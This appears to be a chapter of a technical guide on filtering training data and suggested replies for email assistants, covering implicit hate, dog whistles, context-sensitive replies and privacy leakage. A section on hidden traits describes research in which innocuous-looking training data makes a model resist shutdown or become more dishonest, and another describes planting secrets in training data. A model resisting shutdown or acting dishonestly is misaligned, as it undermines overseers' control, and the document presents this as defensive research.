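Hateful text can remain after every message containing a listed word has been removed. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets from accounts of American hate groups and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets labeled as offensive by an existing classifier and tweets containing a word from either of two blocklists, one of them Hatebase. People read about 19,100 of the remaining tweets and judged 4,909, or 26 percent, to be implicit hate. The share would be far smaller in office mail, but the filtering was stricter than most developers would attempt.

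The researchers then sorted the implicit hate into six types. The most common were complaints that the majority is the real victim (35 percent), praise for hate groups or their ideology (28 percent) and stereotypes or misinformation (25 percent). Irony, veiled threats and claims of inferiority made up most of the rest. These shares are from before the researchers added more examples of the rarer types.

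A classifier that used only n-grams reached an F1 of 64.4 percent at separating these tweets from harmless ones. BERT reached 70.4 percent, and Perspective, which had not been trained on this material, reached 55.2 percent. The n-gram result is surprisingly good for text without listed words. Ordinary words evidently carry some signal when a program weighs thousands of them together, although part of that signal may come from the topics these accounts discuss.

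BERT missed 36 percent of the tweets that praised hate groups or their ideology, but only 9 percent of the ironic tweets and 6 percent of the threats. The last two figures may understate how hard those types are to detect. Both types were rare, so the researchers added examples, many of them found by running another BERT classifier over unlabelled tweets, which favours examples that BERT can recognize. In a sample of 100 misses, 15 contained coded symbols and 19 depended on how two harmless statements were joined, as in "I like him and he's white".

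Training a classifier on text without listed words can help it detect this kind of abuse. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half from hateful examples and half from harmless ones. Of these statements, 98.2 percent contained no words from a profanity list. The researchers used the statements to train HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, and tested it on three collections of human-written text. They measured the chance that it would score a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on the first collection, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the tweets of ElSherief and colleagues, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the third.

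On ToxiGen's own test sentences, the same training raised the score from 0.57 to 0.96. A developer who saw only that figure would badly overestimate the classifier, because artificial sentences resemble each other more than they resemble what people write. The training labels were also rough, because they were based on what GPT-3 had been asked to write. When people checked a sample of its ordinary output, only 68 percent of the statements labeled toxic were toxic.

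### Political code words

Researchers have studied coded terms most closely in politics, where the terms are known as dog whistles. Most listeners hear an ordinary phrase, while a smaller group hears a second, often hostile meaning. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They put terms from the glossary, ordinary group names and slurs into 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and scored the resulting sentences for toxicity with Perspective. Sentences with code words scored clearly lower than the same sentences with the group's ordinary name.

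They also asked GPT-3 what the terms secretly meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5 percent of its answers to a plain question, but in 54.3 percent when the prompt defined a dog whistle and hinted at a secret meaning. It did much better on terms from political speeches (56 percent across all prompts) than on internet slang (29 percent). The model had therefore learned many of the meanings in training, but a filter that used the plain question would have missed most of them.

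Explaining a known term is easier than deciding whether someone is using it as code. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested the harder task with 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Crowd workers were right 67 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right 85 percent of the time without examples, and Google's Gemini 87 percent with a few. Gemini also gave the correct meaning of the term in 74 percent of cases, the best result of any model.

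The models did better when they were given the term and its coded meaning. The researchers searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for terms from the glossary and got over 7 million matches. They then gave GPT-4 each term, its coded meaning and ten sentences at a time, repeated the question three times, and kept a sentence only if GPT-4 classed it as coded every time. This left 16,550 of 100,000 matches. The method discards doubtful cases, so the real number of coded uses may be higher, but it is safe to say that many of the matches were innocent.

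About 96 percent of the sentences that GPT-4 accepted were actually coded in a small labelled set, compared with 85 percent in a check of 400 sentences from the finished collection. Some of the errors involved new coded meanings that were missing from the glossary. In most of the others, the speaker used the coded meaning to criticize it. A program that looks up meanings will mistake these critics for the people they criticize.

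### Current models, in English and Chinese

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, most of them from this year. The posts contain coded language of every sort, including harmless kinds that people use to discuss sex or suicide without losing their audience. The researchers gave each model a plain prompt, which asked whether a post contained coded language, and a guided prompt, which also described eleven general ways to disguise a meaning. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews. The table gives the share of correct answers.

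| Model | English, plain | English, guided | Chinese, plain | Chinese, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Always answering "no coded language" would have scored 55 percent in English and 51 percent in Chinese. With the plain prompt, two of the three models scored not far above that in Chinese. The English test also included a classifier trained on character n-grams. The researchers made sure no keyword appeared in both its training and test posts, and it got 68 percent right, which is a fair estimate of how a filter that learns from known terms performs on terms it has never seen.

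With the guided prompt, GPT-5.4 found 62 percent of the coded expressions instead of 48, but the share of its finds that were correct (its precision) fell from 79 to 71 percent. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend such a prompt for first screening, not for automatic removal. Because they had searched for likely examples, 45 percent of the English posts contained coded language, so precision would be far lower on ordinary mail.

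*Cracking the Code* (2025) also reports that models detect implicit hate better, in both Chinese and English, when they receive descriptions of coding strategies. The choice of model depends on what the filter is for. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a test on Chinese reviews in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest recall and a small Qwen model the highest precision.

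To test a filter in another language, a developer needs speakers of that language to write the test sentences, because translating an English test is not enough. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and it uses different spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Why a list of code words decays

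Adding a code word to a filter list also removes innocent sentences that contain it. Suppose a corpus has 400 sentences with the word "museum", and 20 of them use it to mock older colleagues. Listing "museum" removes all 400, so the entry's precision is 5 percent. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched nine published lists with 21,263 entries for words that had an innocent meaning in old newspapers and have since gained an abusive one without losing the first. After several rounds of strict filtering, they kept 19. One is "snowflake", and a list that contains it will also delete weather reports that use the word. Between them, the 19 words have 73 neutral meanings and 44 derogatory ones.

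The coded meaning then changes, sometimes because people have exposed it. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape while on leave from prison, and critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced the name through speeches in Congress. In 1988 the members who used it were extremely conservative, but soon the members using it were much more liberal, presumably because they were discussing the advertisement. A filter that listed the name would by then have removed mostly criticism of the code.

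Once the filter blocks messages about "the museum", the employees who used it as a code word for a colleague will switch to another word and ask whether "the archive" is coming to lunch. The old entry stays on the list, where it blocks messages about school trips but no longer catches insults.

Developers can partly automate the search for replacements. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, started from published lists, threw out entries that are usually harmless (Hatebase had included "India") and kept 749 words. They then represented every word in a collection of posts as a vector, so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors, and compared them by the cosine of the angle between them:

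cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Any word that scored at least 0.75 against a listed word became a candidate. People rejected 36 percent of the candidates, so someone has to review them. But the method can find "archive" once enough people use it the way they used "museum".

Classifiers also become less accurate on newer text, though it is easy to exaggerate how fast. When Ali and colleagues ran an older hate-speech model on newer posts, its accuracy fell from 90 to 76 percent. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. They attribute such drops to changes in language, but much of GPT-4o's drop has a simpler cause.

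One small model in the study called practically every post harmless. If q is the share of posts that really are harmless, such a model has an F1 on harmless posts of

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that q rose from about 50 to 71 percent, so hateful posts had become much rarer in the sample. That lowers precision, and with it F1, even if a model works as before. These shares and GPT-4o's published scores suggest that the model caught about 80 percent of the hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged about 36 percent of the harmless ones in 2022, up from about 30 percent in 2017.

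The other experiment in *Hatevolution* is better evidence that models have trouble with new words. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that means the same thing, which should not affect whether the sentence is hateful. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9.4 percent of the sentences and Perspective's for 2.9 percent. A model's rank on HateCheck did not reliably predict its rank in either experiment, so a good score on an old test is weak evidence that a model will handle newer language well.

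### What lists still do better

A classifier can miss slurs that a word list would be certain to catch. HateCheck has 144 hateful sentences built around slurs. Perspective flagged 66 percent of them, the two BERT classifiers 60 and 41 percent, and the other commercial service 50 percent. A blocklist with those slurs would have caught all 144. It would also have flagged the 81 sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about themselves, but that does no harm when filtering a response set, since no program should suggest those sentences to a stranger. Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that Perspective rated sentences with some slurs as less toxic than the same sentences with the group's ordinary name.

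Lists are also easier to inspect and repair. If a list blocks a harmless reply, the developer can find the entry responsible and delete it, whereas a model's score of 0.93 comes without an explanation. Language models used as filters also sometimes refuse to analyze abusive text. In the tests by Kruk and colleagues, Google's service blocked Gemini's answers about some of the sentences even with its safety settings turned down, and another model, Mixtral, refused to discuss some of them. A filtering program has to treat a refusal as a match or send the text to a person, because otherwise the worst sentences are the most likely to go unchecked.

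Ali and colleagues combined their updated list with BERT and reached accuracies of up to 95 percent. For code words in particular, a list should only select sentences for a second stage, as in the dog-whistle study.

### Banning words while the model writes

A model barred from writing listed words, as Gmail's Smart Compose is, can still produce an unlisted insult. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested such a ban in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) by having language models continue the openings of sentences from the web. The ban made the continuations somewhat less toxic, but the models still produced toxic text.

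Later methods steer the model by meaning. In one that Hartvigsen and colleagues tested, a classifier takes part in the choice of every word. The program ranks each possible next word w by a weighted sum,

score(w) = λ₁ × log P(w | text so far) + λ₂ × log P(harmless | text so far and w)

where the first probability comes from the language model and the second from the classifier. With equal weights, a likely word loses its place if it makes the sentence look toxic. Human raters scored the results on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive). After hateful prompts, ordinary sentences averaged 3.75 and steered ones 2.97.

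That is an improvement, but 2.97 is still the middle of the scale. Some of the steered sentences had also become harder to detect rather than milder. The researchers used the method both to make hateful text look harmless to the classifier and to make harmless text look hateful. The classifier misjudged 26 percent of the resulting sentences, compared with 17 percent of ordinary ones. A developer who steers a model with one classifier should therefore check the model's output with another.

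### Traits that pass through clean text

Recent experiments have found that a model can pass a preference to another copy of itself through training text that never mentions the preference. No word filter can address this problem, and perhaps no filter for meaning can either. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They delete any output that refers to cats and use 10,000 of the remaining examples to train a second copy of the original model, which never received the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, that copy may favour cats, although those examples contained only numbers.

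According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect appears most consistently when both models derive from the same one, but it can cross between different models if the training examples cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. LoRA may explain the results on open models, but it's unclear whether it explains the effect researchers have found in GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

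For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets. Unlike number sequences, these read like ordinary questions and answers, but training on them changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down. For some of the datasets, a keyword filter and a language model had removed every answer that hinted at the behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets correctly predicted a side effect in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent. The paper also mentions a case outside the laboratory, in which material for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

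These datasets were found by a deliberate search, and models wrote most of their text, so they provide little evidence of how often a corpus of human mail would have such effects. The risk is greater for a company that trains on replies its own assistant drafted, because the model that wrote the replies and the one trained on them may be versions of the same model. Reading the corpus more carefully would not help much. Ye and colleagues detect side effects by asking a model the same questions before and after training and checking whether the behaviour has become more common than chance would explain. A developer can do this by comparing how often the model replies rudely to a few hundred ordinary messages before and after training.

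## Ordinary sentences that are wrong as replies

A model that has learned no abusive language can still hurt people, because a harmless sentence may be a terrible reply to some messages. Suppose someone writes "My father died on Sunday" and the model suggests "That's great news!" The suggestion contains no listed words, code words or personal information. A curator who reads it without the message will approve it, and rightly, since it is a good reply to "We got the contract."

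Agreement causes the same problem. If a colleague writes "Dave is too stupid to run this project", the reply "I agree" insults Dave, and a user who taps it has put the insult in writing. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls such replies context-sensitive, meaning they are safe alone but unsafe after certain messages. One of its examples is "I think so" in answer to a claim that all Black people are violent.

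Deleting these sentences from the response set is a poor remedy. Suppose a program shows "That's great news!" 10,000 times a day, 20 of them in answer to bad news. Deleting the sentence prevents 20 offences and removes 9,980 useful suggestions, a precision of 0.2 percent for that blocklist entry. A rule that checks both the message and the reply would do better, such as one that withholds any reply with "great" when the message contains "died". But that rule also blocks "That's great!" after "My laptop died, but they replaced it for free", and it allows the same reply after "We lost Dad on Sunday."

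### "I love you"

Google's staff tested Smart Reply on their own mail before its release in November 2015. According to Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to almost anything. Google had trained the model to produce likely replies, and "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are very common in mail. When a message gave little indication of the right answer, these sentences had the highest probability. The model also had no information about who was writing to whom. It would suggest the same replies to a boss and a long-lost sibling, as The Awl's *Love Communicated* recounts.

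Google's remedy was to score the reply against the message. The program divides the probability of a reply to this message by some measure of how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form, the score is

score(x, y) = P(y | x) / P(y)

In an invented example, a model scores two possible replies to "Could you send me the slides?" "I love you" makes up 2 percent of all replies, and the model gives it a probability of 1.5 percent for this message. "Sending them now." makes up 0.01 percent of all replies, and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. "I love you" ranks higher by probability alone, but dividing each probability by the reply's share of all replies gives "I love you" a score of 0.75 and "Sending them now." a score of 100.

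The Daily Dot's *Gmail's Smart Reply Blurs the Line Between People and Brands* (2018) reports instead that Google added an "affection filter" and the phrase never appeared again. Google did not mention such a ban in its own explanation. Kannan and colleagues give "i love you" as an example of the reply clusters that people defined by hand, so the phrase probably remained available for messages where it was appropriate.

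The new score still doesn't account for the relationship between sender and recipient. It measures how people usually answer the words of a message, so if a manager writes "Love you all, what a quarter!", an affectionate reply can score very well even though it may be the wrong way to answer a manager.

### Banning "him" and "her"

Smart Compose's guesses of "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse also produced ordinary sentences that were wrong in context, but here Google chose a blocklist. Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, which carries Reuters interviews, reports that a Google research scientist noticed the investor example in January 2018. The team of about 15 tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased and useful. It then banned gendered pronouns, and Google applied the policy to Smart Reply's list as well. According to Mashable's *Google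 got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*, Google said the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018.

This blocklist is unusually good. English has only a few gendered pronouns, so the program can catch them all. The ban affected fewer than 1 percent of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something.

The ban blocks some correct suggestions, such as "Wish her luck from me" in answer to "My sister has her interview tomorrow". A more precise rule would allow a pronoun that the sender has already used for the same person. The program would then have to work out whom each pronoun refers to, which is harder than matching words. In "My sister is meeting her new boss", for example, "her" refers to the sister, so the program can't infer the boss's gender from it.

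The ban also misses gendered words that aren't pronouns, as in "Congrats, man!" or "I'll ask my wife." In French, "Je suis ravie" marks the writer as a woman without a gendered pronoun. Global News found that predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still offered "policeman" and "salesman".

Google Translate took another approach and began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation (Johnson, 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*). A reply feature that shows three suggestions would use two of them this way.

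Another option is "they", but people disagree about that too. *One-Size-Fits-All* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023) asked 491 crowd workers in the United States to compare suggested replies. About four in ten of those who judged messages with names thought a system should never infer gender from a name. Others wrote "he" for Tony without hesitation, and some found the singular "they" incoherent or ungrammatical. Because opinion is so divided, withholding the suggestion may well annoy the fewest people.

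### What people find wrong with suggestions

*I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest study of bad email suggestions. It began with roughly half-hour interviews with 15 employees of a large North American technology company. The employees liked suggestions for quick confirmations and logistics. Their complaints concerned the controls, the content of the replies and the social situation. Some feared that tapping a suggestion would send the email immediately. One estimated that half of all suggestions seemed impolite because they were so curt. The same person recalled that when a friend shared good news in a messaging app, the app suggested "How did that happen?" and "I am not interested".

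From the interviews, the researchers drew seven types of problem that they could test. The examples are theirs, some of them shortened or paraphrased.

| Type | Message | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonant | "They said I'm in good health." | "That's too bad." |
| Confusing | "Here are the documents." | "You are very special." |
| Impolite | "Will you be around?" | "No." |
| Unprofessional | "Could you resend it?" | "Yup." |
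| Too positive | "I will send you the attachments later today." | "You are fantastic!" |
| Gender-assuming | The sender feels ill and plans to see a doctor. | "Let me know what he says." |
| Cultural | "Do you want to get a coffee?" | "I am down for that." |

The researchers put together 132 such pairs. They took 54.5 percent of the replies unchanged from those in use at a large email provider in April 2019, and edited another 29.5 percent, for instance by adding a pronoun. Each pair appeared in 12 versions, which varied the sender (coworker, supervisor, mentor, friend, sibling or parent) and whether the message had a greeting and closing. Six people judged each version, for a total of 9,504 ratings from 259 judges. The judges rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, said whether they would send it unchanged, and could rewrite it.

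Judges found the dissonant replies the least appropriate, worse even than the impolite ones. They also rated confusing replies as less appropriate than unprofessional ones. A developer with limited time should therefore look for replies that clash with the message before looking for slang, although slang is much easier to put on a list.

The judges rewrote the reply in 70.2 percent of cases. They added words in 78.6 percent of these rewrites and removed words in 11.4 percent. Impolite replies grew the most, by 6.9 words on average, compared with 4.4 for dissonant replies and 4.2 for confusing ones. The judges added "thanks" or "thank you" to 16.4 percent of the rewritten replies and "sorry" to 10.9 percent. Many of the replies were too short for their message, which is a problem for a feature that depends on short replies.

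The sender made little difference. Judges would have sent 35.6 percent of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6 percent to a parent. Each type of sender had 1,584 ratings, so chance could produce a gap of about three points between two of them. Replies to supervisors also got the lowest ratings for appropriateness and the most rewrites, so the small effect is probably real. When the message had a greeting and closing, the share of replies judges would have sent unchanged was 0.6 points lower. Robertson and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but with 4,752 ratings on each side, it is well within what chance would produce.

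The gender-assuming replies received good ratings, but the judges objected to the assumed gender in more than 80 of their written explanations. A developer who collected only ratings would have concluded that these replies were fine. The 70.2 percent figure does not estimate how often real suggestions need correcting, because the researchers had chosen the pairs for their faults.

### Too cheerful

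Robertson and colleagues also analysed 8.3 million suggestions that Outlook showed to users in North America in May and June 2019. The suggested replies were shorter and more positive than the full set they were chosen from, and the ones people clicked were slightly shorter and more positive still. A system that learns from clicks could drift further in that direction. Positive suggestions can also pressure users. Someone who is asked "Could you work on this over the weekend?" may find it harder to refuse when the suggested reply is "Yes, absolutely".

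Gmail had the same tendency. For *EnronSR* (2024), Shay, Davidson and Grinberg created 150 Gmail accounts in May 2022, sent them old mail from the energy company Enron, and recorded Smart Reply's suggestions. A program that rates the mood of sentences classed 81.2 percent of the suggestions as positive, and it classed the employees' real replies as negative twice as often as the suggestions. One employee had answered a message with "I do not want my name in the article", but Smart Reply suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." The last might have given the permission that the employee wanted to refuse.

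A positive reply is often the right one, so 81.2 percent is not an error rate. The audit also predates Gmail's move to generated replies. When Shay and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the same mail, its replies were less positive and closer in length to what the employees wrote.

### Agreeing with an insult

A model learns when to agree from the people in its corpus, and people often agree with offensive comments. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. Five crowd workers labelled each thread. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42 percent agreed with the comment, compared with 13 percent of the replies to harmless ones. The researchers suspect that most people who disagree with an offensive comment don't reply, so their disagreement would be missing from the corpus.

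They then continued the threads with GPT-3 and with DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Replies from both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

Filtering the words did little to prevent this. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases before training, and the model did learn to avoid those phrases. But 179 of its 2,000 replies were still offensive, and only six of these (3.35 percent) contained a term from a list of 378 bad words and patterns. GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies, 154 of them with a listed term. Most of the offensive replies insulted someone directly, in wording the list didn't cover, but a good number were offensive only because they agreed with the message they answered.

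Google's correction for "I love you", which divides a reply's score by how common the reply is, would make this worse by moving "I agree" up the ranking after offensive comments. If a tenth of all comments were offensive, the Reddit figures imply that about 16 percent of all replies would express agreement. Among replies to offensive comments the share is 42 percent, 2.6 times the overall share.

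Baheti and colleagues also trained models to control whether a reply agrees with a comment. Their best version agreed with offensive comments 19 percent less often than the uncorrected model and wrote 29 percent fewer offensive replies. Agreement was hard to detect. Even for a reply directly below the comment, their best classifier had an F1 of only 0.46. Part of the difficulty lies in the task, since the crowd workers also often disagreed about whether a reply agreed with the comment.

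### Checking the pair

The most direct remedy is a classifier that reads the message and the reply together. Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety, a dataset of about 11,000 message-reply pairs, for training one. For three of its five categories, crowd workers labelled the pairs as safe or unsafe. The researchers first showed workers the reply alone and kept it only if it was harmless, then showed it with the message, so that any offence came from the combination. Anyone testing a response set can use the same procedure.

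The five categories are replies that mock the user, ignore a risk to the user's health, give medical advice without the expertise, agree with something toxic, or express a prejudice. In the worst example, the reply to a question about suicide calls it a good option. The researchers defined a sixth category, opinions on sensitive topics such as politicians, but left it out of the dataset because countries and cultures differ on what is sensitive.

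Sun and colleagues found that existing tools, including Perspective, did badly on these pairs. They recommend two checks in sequence, one on the reply alone and one on the pair. This suits a system with a fixed set of replies, because the developer can run the first check once, before release, and then run only the second for each message.

A pair classifier can use only the text it receives. If the message is "Are you coming tomorrow?" and an email from three days earlier says the event is a funeral, the reply "Can't wait!" will pass unless the classifier also reads the earlier email. The classifier may also do worse on office email than on its test data, since most of DiaSafety's conversations come from Reddit.

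### Suggesting nothing

Smart Reply's first stage was a small network, called the triggering model, that determined whether to suggest replies to a message. Kannan and colleagues wanted it to exclude messages on sensitive topics, open-ended questions, and mail that needs no answer, such as advertisements. But they trained it to predict whether the recipient would answer from a phone. Its inputs were the words of the message and facts such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book.

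People do answer news of a death, often at once, so such a model would rate a close friend's message about a funeral as an excellent candidate for suggestions. The model ranked a random answered message above a random unanswered one 85 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how well it handles sensitive topics. Kannan and colleagues also thought it might be useful to trigger slightly too often, because an unused suggestion does little harm. That is true for a meeting invitation, but suggesting "Great!" under the news of a death hurts the user even if they never send it.

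Sensitive messages therefore need a separate detector, trained on examples that people have labelled as sensitive. Global News reports that Google banned mentions of tragic events from its predictive features. With such a ban, the program could still reply cheerfully to a message about a tragedy, and the ban could even block a condolence.

Showing no suggestions also has drawbacks. Lucy and colleagues tested a Google reply tool for chat apps and an email reply system, and found that some messages got no suggestions because of a single word. These words included the name "Adolph", the spelling "freeeezing" and the names of most countries. A person who writes about travelling home to Serbia gets no suggestions, presumably because the developers wanted to avoid a blunder about some other country. Still, some of the judges preferred no suggestion to a bad one, and when they rejected a reply that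 wrongly treated the sender as a parent, they wanted the system to hide it in 80.7 percent of cases.

### Offering the opposite

Smart Reply also tries to give the user a choice between affirmative and negative replies. If at least one of the top two suggestions is clearly affirmative and none of the top three is negative, it searches the negative replies on its list and puts the best one in third place. It does the reverse when all the suggestions are negative.

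For the message about Dave, this could add "I don't think so" below two forms of agreement, so the user could defend Dave with one tap. But the agreeing replies would still appear, and in better positions. Of the suggestions people used, 45 percent were in the first position and 20 percent were in the third.

The rule doesn't help with the message about the father's death, because it contrasts yes with no rather than cheerful with sad. "No, I can't." is as poor a reply to news of a death as "Yes, I can." The 2022 audit also found that the rule had not made Gmail's suggestions balanced in tone.

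A forced refusal can also be rude, since bare refusals were among the replies that judges lengthened most. Kannan and colleagues' negative candidates for a meeting invitation included both "No, I can't." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Curators can delete bare refusals like the first and keep politer ones like the second.

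## Personal information that no pattern marks

A reply can also do harm by telling a stranger something private that no detector recognizes. Scrubbing works on phone numbers and surnames because their form distinguishes them from the surrounding text, but much of what people confide has no such form. Several ordinary facts may together identify one person. Whether a sentence is private may depend on the conversation, and a password may be a dictionary word.

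### A dentist, a town and an illness

Consider the message "The new dentist in Harrow Bay went home early, it's her epilepsy again." Suppose the country has 300 million inhabitants, of whom one in 2,000 is a dentist, one in 150 has epilepsy and one in 15,000 lives in Harrow Bay. If these facts are independent of each other, the expected number of people who match all three is

300,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/150 × 1/15,000 ≈ 0.07

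The country has 150,000 dentists and two million people with epilepsy, and Harrow Bay has 20,000 residents, but probably only one person belongs to all three groups. The town has about ten dentists, and the chance that at least one of the other nine also has epilepsy is about 6 percent. The words "new" and "her" narrow it down further. A patient who reads the sentence knows who it is about, and a stranger could probably find out from the clinics' websites.

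Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers, meaning facts that identify nobody alone but may identify someone in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the older evidence on them. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and gender single out 87 percent of the US population. This is possible because the three facts allow over two billion combinations for a few hundred million people. In mobile phone records, four points in place and time singled out 95 percent of users. Messages such as "just landed in Oslo" and "stuck at the Leeds office" also reveal where someone was and when.

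A named-entity model would probably mask "Harrow Bay", but a reader can still work out the town if the next message mentions the ferry strike and the lighthouse museum. Removing the job would help more, because about 130 people in the town have epilepsy. A scrubber can therefore leave most of the facts in place as long as it breaks up the combination, but it has to track the facts across the whole conversation. It also cannot account for what a reader already knows, such as the dentist's receptionist, who could identify the person from the words "went home early" alone.

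### Private in one setting, public in another

Priya's privacy doesn't suffer when she tells her doctor that she is pregnant, but it does when her sister tells Priya's employer, even if the words are the same. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the relevant standard contextual integrity. Under this standard, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting, so no information is inherently private or public. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shared it.

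When a reply system is trained on mail, news that Priya chose to tell her sister can reach the mail provider's other customers, whom she did not choose to tell. A scrubber processes only the words, so it has to apply the same rule to her sister's "Congratulations on the baby!" as to the same sentence on a public announcement.

Even a name may need different treatment depending on who mentions it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) prepared interview transcripts for an anonymization test. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. They also removed a film's title if the speaker had directed the film. A named-entity model marks the company in both cases because it classifies the name, not the speaker's relation to it.

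Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that neither scrubbing nor differential privacy can guarantee meaningful privacy for language models, because both rest on assumptions much narrower than the social norms people live by. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text explicitly produced for public use.

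The criticism of scrubbing is hard to answer, but few mail providers will accept its conclusion, since it rules out learning from mail at all. Public forum posts are the obvious substitute, but people write differently on forums, and they post facts about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. A curated response set avoids most of the difficulty. Anyone might send "Congratulations!", so it reveals nothing about any particular person wherever it appears.

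### Secrets made of ordinary words

Security advice often recommends passphrases, which are passwords made of several random words, such as "copper walnut Tuesday", because they are hard to guess. But each of these words occurs in thousands of harmless messages, and nothing in their form suggests a secret. Single-word passwords such as "volcano" and email names without the @ sign and domain are no easier to recognize.

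A detector therefore has to rely on a clue such as "the alarm phrase is", which may be in the message when the reply contains only the phrase's three words. Deleting every sentence that mentions a password would remove the clue and usually the secret, but also "I forgot my password" and the helpful answers to it.

Counting how many people wrote a phrase works better. Probably only one person has written "copper walnut Tuesday", so requiring at least five distinct users keeps it out of a response set. The same rule is of little use for the training text of a generative model, because most long sentences also have only one author, and without them the model could learn little beyond stock phrases.

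### What models repeat after scrubbing

Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Combing for Credentials*, measured how many secrets a reply system can reveal after a scrubber misses them. They trained GPT-2, a small generative model with 124 million parameters, on 100,000 message–reply pairs from Reddit. They planted secrets in some of the replies, including 100 email names and 100 passwords. Their scrubber removed only full email addresses, IP addresses and Social Security numbers. The researchers then sent the system messages, as a customer would, and read the three replies it suggested each time.

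When each secret appeared in ten different pairs, 20 messages were enough to make the first model produce 22 of the 100 email names and 37 of the 100 passwords. In a separate test, it produced 17 of 100 complete logins, each an email name with its password. A second model with about twice as many parameters produced 23 email names, 41 passwords and 12 logins. When each secret appeared only once, neither model produced any.

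These figures do not show how often a scrubber misses something, because the researchers chose secrets that their own scrubber would miss. They also depend on an attacker having tampered with the training data. Without tampering, the suggestions contained no complete logins, and nothing meaningful came out when each secret appeared five times. But a guest Wi-Fi password could plausibly appear ten times, and deleting duplicate messages would not have helped, because each of the ten copies was in a different pair.

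Some of the leakage was easy to prevent. The 37 passwords came from a system that picked each word partly at random. With beam search, which keeps only the most probable openings, the number fell to 15 because the three suggestions were nearly identical and revealed less. Stopping the training after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the number of leaked email names from 22 to 3, though 22 passwords still leaked. Early stopping also improved the model's predictions on new text, so a developer has no reason to train for longer. Perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, fell from 48.3 to 43.4. A perplexity of 48 corresponds to a choice among 48 equally likely words.

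*Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test for leaks that used no planted text. The researchers trained a small model on Reddit posts by 4.4 million users, ran it through the same posts, and kept every word sequence that it predicted correctly and that only one user had written. They found 3,757 such sequences, of which 759 were longer than nine words, counting punctuation marks as words. Nearly all of the long ones came from automated accounts that had posted the same notice between 50 and 34,372 times. The other 31 would still be a problem if one of them contained a diagnosis.

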